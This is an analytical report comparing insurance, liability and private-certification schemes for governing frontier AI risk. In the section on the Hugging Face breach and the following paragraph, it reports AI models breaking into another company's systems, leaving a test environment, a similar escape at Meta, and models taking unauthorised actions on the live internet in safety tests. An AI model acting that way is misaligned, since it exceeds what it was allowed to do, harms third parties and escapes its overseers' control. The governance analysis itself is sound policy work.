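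Part of the revenue would go to safety research, through a formula that favours projects with many backers. In the formula's standard form, if four developers each give a project $1 million, it receives $16 million in total, but if one developer gives it $4 million, it receives no extra money.

Trout accepts that the whole programme can be seen as a tax on risk. Like Soares's scheme, it covers the risk of extinction without waiting for a near miss. It also lets developers reveal how dangerous their work is without revealing the work itself. Unlike vouching, it has no private insurer who loses money if the price is too low and can insist on changes. The government bears the loss, and a survey gives it no power to suspend a system.

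### Private regulators who do not pay

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) develop an idea they first posted in December 2019. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that the industry bodies with this knowledge are not accountable to voters. In a regulatory market, the government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators who can show that they achieve this outcome, and every car company must hire one of them.

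The private regulator can write rules, collect fines and inspect its clients' systems. For example, it might analyse data from the cars to find behaviour that makes accidents more likely, or modify their software. Companies can switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, but every regulator has to deliver the outcomes the government requires. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence. It may also limit each regulator's share of the market, so that companies always have others to switch to.

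Under private regulation or certification, as in vouching, the state chooses the goal and a private party works out how to reach it. But a voucher pays when a client does harm, while a private regulator or certifier loses at most its licence and reputation. Suppose a certifier earns $1 million a year from a developer who might cause an $88 million incident, and would lose a licence worth $20 million if that happened. The certifier profits from keeping the client as long as the yearly chance of the incident is below 5%. An insurer who covers the incident for a $1 million premium loses money on average once the chance exceeds about 1.1%. A licence worth $88 million would make the certifier equally strict, but only if the government always revoked it after an incident.

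*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the Transparency Coalition, which favours such audits, cites Arthur Andersen as proof that auditors have a lot to lose. The accounting firm collapsed after approving Enron's books, but the threat of ruin didn't stop it from approving them.

The choice between certifiers and insurers became a public dispute in 2026. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) argues against proposals for "independent verification organisations", licensed private bodies that assess developers. Developers would usually choose and pay these bodies, as securities issuers chose and paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A licensing authority could punish lenient verifiers, but it would need the same expertise that the verifiers were hired to supply.

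Supporters point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil replies that fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, backed the laboratory when it began in 1894. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but buyers demand a reliable mark because they are usually the people a product could hurt. The victims of an AI system, however, often have no connection to its developer or its users.

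Weil would therefore put an insurer in the verifier's place. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, while insurers would hire evaluators, monitor developers and make cover conditional on fixing faults. The insurer's role would be close to that of a voucher for AI owners. But insurers can be lenient too. An insurer that ignores a 1% yearly risk has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and may win business from more careful rivals. Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor when a catastrophe is too large for any insurer to cover. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests that all developers of the most advanced models share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do.

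Legislators have so far preferred auditors. Illinois now requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In September, California's governor signed two laws that set criteria for verification organisations and create a register of auditors. From January 2029, unregistered auditors may not do the audits that the laws cover, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association objected to separate Californian standards. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers.

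One case already illustrates the worry about who pays. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face breach using credits that OpenAI paid for. This shows how easily an investigator can come to depend on the company it investigates, though it doesn't show that METR was lenient. An insurer would be no better at testing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Weil's plan gives someone a financial reason to improve the tests, but that helps only if better tests are possible.

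Connecticut will pilot voluntary verification of AI models. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verification organisations between July 2027 and June 2030. A second act the same year replaced the section with similar provisions. If a developer's model passes, the developer can offer this as evidence when a private party sues it for injury or property damage over a risk the verification covered. It cannot use the evidence against the state, and it loses the benefit if it was reckless, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

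Under the act, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own targets, which the department can accept or reject, although Fathom, a non-profit that promotes verification organisations, describes the state as setting the safety goals. This gives private verifiers more say than Hadfield and Clark intended. The department can revoke a verifier's approval if a verified model causes the harm that the programme was supposed to prevent and the failure reflects a serious flaw in the verifier's methods, but even then the verifier pays nothing to the victim. Connecticut must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, which may show whether developers want verification when it offers only help in court.

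### An insurer for a software agent

In December 2025, Botao Hu and Bangdao Chen proposed a scheme in which an insurer does pay. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) is about software agents that buy, sell and negotiate online with little supervision. An insurer deposits money, called a stake, in a shared registry and links it to a particular agent. The agent pays a premium and may leave a deposit of its own with the insurer. In return for providing cover, the insurer can read the agent's private records, which secure hardware can protect from tampering. Users can refuse to deal with an agent that has no cover.

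Suppose an agent misuses a customer's account and causes a $10,000 loss. The customer files a claim with evidence and a small bond. The insurer inspects the agent's records and either pays or refuses. If it refuses, the customer can appeal by posting a larger bond, which the insurer must match. An independent verifier then decides the case. If the customer wins, compensation comes out of the insurer's stake. The loser of an appeal forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee.

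Hu and Chen prove that there is an equilibrium in which the agent is honest and the insurer pays every valid claim, if three conditions hold:

- 2L + B > F, so that the customer gains by appealing
- S ≥ L, so that the insurer can pay
- D + V > G, so that the agent loses more than it gains by misbehaving

L is the customer's loss, B the bond for an appeal, F the verifier's fee and S the insurer's stake. D is the agent's deposit, V the value of its future business and G its gain from misconduct. The first condition counts the customer's loss twice. Counting it once gives the stricter condition L + B > F, which is still easy to meet when losses are large.

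The insurer's stake does not appear in the third condition. As in vouching, insurance alone does not deter the client, who must also stand to lose a deposit or future business. If the agent can gain $3,000 from misconduct and has left a $1,000 deposit, its future business must be worth more than $2,000. The proof assumes that misconduct is always detected. If only one case in four were detected, the future business would have to be worth more than $11,000.

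The proof also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. With a $1,000 bond and a $500 fee, paying the $10,000 claim costs the insurer $9,000 after it keeps the agent's deposit. Refusing costs it $11,500 if the verifier upholds the claim, but the insurer gains the customer's $1,000 bond if the verifier wrongly rejects it. Leaving reputation aside, the insurer would do better on average by refusing valid claims if the verifier wrongly rejected more than 20% of them.

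Hu and Chen report no experiments. They leave several problems open, including collusion between insurers and agents, and failures that hit many agents at once because they run on the same underlying model. An insurer covering many of these agents might face claims on all of them at once.

The scheme is close to vouching because the insurer pays for the client's misconduct, inspects its private records and can punish it under the contract. It also partly addresses the problem of agents whose owners nobody can identify, since the money is in place before the agent acts. But it compensates only the customer's loss. It has no fines to make up for undetected cases and no bounty hunters to look for them. It is also voluntary. Customers can insist that an agent they deal with is insured, but a stranger whose computer the agent attacks cannot, and an escaped system has no reason to buy insurance.

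### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who pays, and when | Who sets the price | Who may inspect or restrict the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's vouching | Client pays premiums; voucher pays fines after conviction | State sets fines; vouchers set premiums | Voucher, by contract |
| Hanson's foom liability | Owner and insurer, after a harm | Legal formula for damages; insurers for premiums | Insurer, by contract |
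| Soares's apocalypse insurance | Developer, before any harm | Possibly prediction markets | Nobody specified |
| Weil's near-miss damages with compulsory insurance | Developer and insurer, after a near miss that does harm | Juries for damages; insurers for premiums | Insurer, by contract |
| Trout's government insurance | Developer, before each training run | Government, using a survey of experts | Nobody by contract |
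| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Developer, for continuing oversight | Competing private regulators | Licensed private regulator |
| Hu and Chen's insured agents | Agent pays premiums; insurer pays after a valid claim | Competing insurers | Insurer, by contract |

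## What insurers have done about AI risk

Hanson's proposals need insurers who will sell enough cover to pay large awards, charge premiums close to the expected harm, and make their clients safer. The evidence from older industries on these three points is mixed.

### Where insurance has reduced harm

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives two conditions for insurance to reduce harm despite moral hazard. Clients must be taking too little care to begin with, or the insurer has nothing to correct. The insurer must also reduce risk by more than its cover increases it by encouraging carelessness. For example, if cover alone would raise the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 3%, the insurer's inspections must bring it below 2% to make accidents less likely than they were without insurance.

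Car insurance has reduced some risks and increased others. Insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that American drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30% safer, which supports Hanson's example of the black box. But these drivers volunteered and were already safer than average, so a reckless driver might respond differently. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance also causes moral hazard. In the studies Trout reviews, pollution insurance seems to reduce large accidents such as oil spills, but sometimes makes small, frequent pollution worse.

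American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some compulsory cover for nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Trout considers these efforts serious, though the company was already insuring plant operators at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

Cyber insurers have priced their risks better than they have reduced them. In 2017 they paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims, even though the NotPetya attack alone caused about $3 billion of insured losses. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements unevenly. Some also hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information. Hanson's reader had predicted that vouchers would behave the same way.

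Trout concludes that insurers reduce harm most when accidents are rare, are very large and hurt bystanders, and when a specialist insurer covers a few big clients. Ordinary competition protects bystanders less than customers, who can avoid a product that hurts them. Large policies also justify closer inspection, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

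The findings support Hanson's choice of strict liability. Under negligence, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit its losses by keeping standards low. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for accidents whatever the standard is. The findings also show a drawback of competition between vouchers. An insurer that pays to make a client safer can lose that client to a rival that did not bear the cost and can charge a lower premium. Monopoly insurers therefore tend to invest more in prevention. But a client with only one possible voucher could not escape harsh terms, so competition cannot easily be removed from Hanson's proposal.

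### Would insurance make AI developers safer?

Hanson wants AI owners to buy insurance because the damages they owe might exceed their wealth. Trout examined whether developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most cover any company can buy. On 2025 figures, which have dated quickly, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to pay by raising more money. Trout had expected developers' inability to pay damages to be the main problem and was surprised to find that it was not.

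The $20 billion test leaves out the largest harms, since a company that can pay $20 billion still cannot pay for a $1 trillion disaster. An insurer couldn't pay for it either, because all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital. Insurance therefore does little to solve the judgment-proof problem for rich developers, who can already pay for the harms that insurers could cover.

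Trout finds other reasons for insurance stronger. Developers are racing for customers, and safety research also benefits rivals who did not pay for it. One company's disaster could ruin the reputation of all the others. The first developer to build a dangerous system is also likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, but an insured developer has to pay a premium every year whether or not its managers believe in the risk.

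An insurer can limit moral hazard by making clients pay part of each loss, inspecting their systems, refusing claims after gross negligence, and charging careful clients less. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell careful AI developers from careless ones. Trout largely accepts this and expects crude premiums based on a company's size and the sectors it serves. Such premiums, like a fee on computing power, would give developers a reason to deploy less AI but not to make it safer. Insurers would have to encourage care through conditions instead, such as requiring certain protections against hostile instructions before selling a policy.

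Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but only if governments require it and design the requirement well. Under Trout's design, a few leading developers would have to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, without the usual exclusions. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would have no independent reason to challenge its parent. Trout expects little benefit from a looser rule requiring many companies to hold about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm.

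Insurers may not sell the cover that the stricter rule requires. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they would charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million. At 10%, a $500 million policy costs $50 million a year, so the insurer would break even if it paid one full claim every ten years. If the real risk is much lower, most of the premium is a charge for uncertainty, and the premium exceeds the expected harm, which vouching requires it to match.

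### Exclusions and small policies

Most business policies still in force don't mention AI, so they probably cover it. Insurers are preparing to change this, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. More than 60 American insurers filed to exclude AI from their policies in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a lawsuit.

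Filing an AI exclusion gives an insurer the option to use it, and AIG says it has no current plans to do so. Fathom also paid for the CSIS paper, which recommends the licensed verifiers that Fathom promotes, so Fathom had some reason to want the market's failures stressed. The paper does include the opposing view of Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law. They point out that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a separate AI market to grow as the cyber market did. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

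The cover on sale is small beside the losses that people fear:

| Cover or loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Most that Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, offers one client | $25 million |
| Most that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers one client | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks, October 2025 | Up to $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors | $1.5 billion |
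| Cover Trout would require for catastrophes | At least $2 billion |
| Cover McCluskey would require | $10 billion to $100 billion |

If the policy extended to punitive damages, OpenAI's reported cover would pay for all of the $88 million incident in the earlier foom liability example and about 11% of the $2.816 billion incident.

The limits are low partly because many clients use the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million, each with a 1% yearly chance of a full claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $200 million. If one faulty model would cause all the claims at once, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion, so it would need far more capital to sell the same policies.

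Insurers also have little to base a price on. The AI losses CSIS lists range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada paid over a chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, judged that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability. Two concern the largest possible loss and the insurer's ability to see what the client is doing. CSIS describes the third as the frequency of losses in one passage and their average size in another, but insurers lack good data on both.

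*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry cooperated. They would need shared records of incidents, standards for safe systems, and models of how one failure could cause many claims. Past claims alone will be a poor guide to future losses because AI changes so fast. GovAI expects ordinary policies to be insufficient for catastrophes such as a loss of control over AI, and suggests government support or bonds whose buyers bear part of the loss.

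Insurers can sometimes price a risk without data on past losses. Trout finds that they have handled rare dangers fairly well when they had thought about them, as with nuclear accidents, and badly when they had overlooked them, as with terrorism before the September 11 attacks. The American government has since required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would make insurers consider more scenarios, though they would still have to guess how likely each one is.

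A few specialists already sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re agrees an error rate with the client and pays if the system does worse. AIUC, which insures AI agents, requires clients to meet its own safety and reliability standard, AIUC-1, and outside testers check the clients every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, holds an AIUC policy. AIUC's policy is the closest existing arrangement to a voucher's contract, since the client accepts inspection and conditions in return for cover.

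It is too early to know whether these policies prevent harm. Clients choose whether to buy them, and those who expect to pass the tests have the most reason to do so. A developer whose system endangers strangers can avoid the tests by going uninsured. When Trout surveyed the specialist policies in 2025, they covered only small and medium-sized losses from AI products, where customers already push developers to improve.

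### The Hugging Face breach as an insurance case

Hugging Face was such a stranger when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. AI companies usually limit what they owe a business customer to twelve months of fees, but Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so no such limit applied. Hugging Face would have to sue under ordinary liability law and, unless a court applied strict liability, prove that OpenAI was negligent. It could also have faced claims from its own customers, but CSIS reports that the models touched no customer data. Hugging Face demanded $100 million in computing power for community defences and a full log of what the models did. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. The Justice Department has long prosecuted people who hack into companies, but Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability*, reports that autonomous systems make it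 harder to say who is criminally responsible for a break-in.

Security officers who reviewed the breach advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a runaway AI agent does. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents lies in policies that neither mention nor price that exposure.

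The organisation that drafts standard American policy wording confirmed on 10 July that it was working on exclusions for AI agents, six days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Insurers were therefore already worried. CSIS presents new exclusions as the market's reaction to the breach, but gives no example of an insurer that changed its terms because of it.

The earlier count of three to five of Hanson's conditions was only an illustration, and a strict court might find fewer, because much about the breach remains disputed:

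| Hanson's condition | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| The AI was improving itself | No sign of this |
| It acted as an agent | Yes |
| It had a wide scope of tasks | Probably, though the test itself was narrow |
| It deceived people intentionally | No sign of this |
| Its owner monitored it negligently | Arguably; the intrusion lasted about four days |
| Its values changed greatly | No sign of this |
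| It fought its owners for control | Arguably, by leaving the test environment |
| It stole property | Disputed; CSIS reports stolen credentials but also that nothing was stolen |

If the court found only one of the conditions, the damages would be $4 million on the same figures, compared with $64 million for five. By comparison, raising the estimated harm from $1 million to $10 million multiplies the damages by only 5.5. An insurer would therefore have to predict how a court will interpret the list of conditions, which may affect the damages more than the amount of harm does.

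The breach was one of several near misses that summer. Meta disclosed a similar escape in August. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. These incidents support Hanson's expectation that smaller failures will come before a catastrophe. Insurers can also count such failures, although rates from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour may be a poor guide to ordinary use.

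### An insurer owned by the developers

In September 2026, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), proposed that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. Trout has a stake in the business as a research fellow at AIUC, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026), but completed the 2025 study before joining and without the company's money.

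*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, begins with the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged brick buildings and better firefighting equipment. A closer model for AI insurance is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American nuclear operators own. To buy its policies, an operator must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects and grades plants. The grades affect premiums, and poor ones embarrass managers in front of their peers.

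In a mutual, members pay premiums into a common fund, elect the board, and get back any money left over, so each member loses money when another has an accident. Suppose five developers own equal shares and one has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion loss. The other four would bear $1.6 billion of that loss, so a review that halves the chance saves them a combined $8 million a year on average. Developers also understand the technology far better than an ordinary insurer, and could lend engineers to the mutual.

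A competing voucher would have to hire that expertise, but it bears the whole insured loss and doesn't compete with its client. Developers in a mutual might use reviews to learn a rival's secrets or to burden a newcomer. They might also go easy on one another because they review each other in turn. A client can leave a bad voucher, but Trout expects the mutual to be the only insurer of its kind, so members couldn't switch to another. That monopoly would, however, let the mutual keep the benefit of its safety research.

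A mutual also has its own reason for secrecy. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging facts about both began to emerge. Other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and they did. A voucher may want to hide one client's offence, but here the whole industry wanted the facts hidden. Nuclear peer review could still be severe, partly because a government regulator backed it. The institute once forced out two senior executives at a plant's owner by leaking information to the regulator.

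Developers may not form a mutual unless someone makes them. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to hold developers jointly liable for losses that one of them cannot pay, giving them a reason to watch each other and set up a mutual. But American nuclear operators have shared liability for large accidents since 1975, and Trout notes that they created no mutual or effective system of self-regulation until after Three Mile Island. Trout therefore proposes that the government threaten to make insurers cover developers jointly, at higher premiums, if the developers do not organise themselves.

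### Is AI liability insurance compulsory anywhere?

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require AI developers or deployers in general to carry liability insurance. The CSIS review of laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China describes no such requirement. Existing insurance rules can still apply to particular uses of AI. For example, nearly every American state requires car owners to carry insurance, and Weil offers this requirement as a model for AI developers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants compulsory insurance like that required of nuclear operators.

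Governments have chosen other measures. New York and Illinois require outside audits of frontier developers. In March 2026, China issued guidelines that encourage insurers to cover AI, to speed its adoption. The European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, although its revised product liability rules now cover software. Compulsory insurance would have limited effect where victims struggle to prove that anyone is liable.

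Some critics think liability would not be enough even when backed by insurance. Dattani and the other proponents of the mutual argue that courts are slow and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standard reports of AI incidents, because cyber insurers never collected such data properly on their own. Trout accepts that insurance works badly for harms that are spread thinly, appear decades later or have no clear cause, and that it cannot replace the police in cases of deliberate misuse.

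Insurance could also weaken regulation if governments came to rely on insurers and never developed their own expertise. Trout replies that insurance and regulation can support each other, as when car insurers tested airbags and then lobbied the government to require them. The nuclear case suggests that insurers need the state for more than Hanson allows. In his proposal, the state sets the price of harm and leaves prevention to private contracts, but the American government also kept the power to revoke a nuclear operator's licence.
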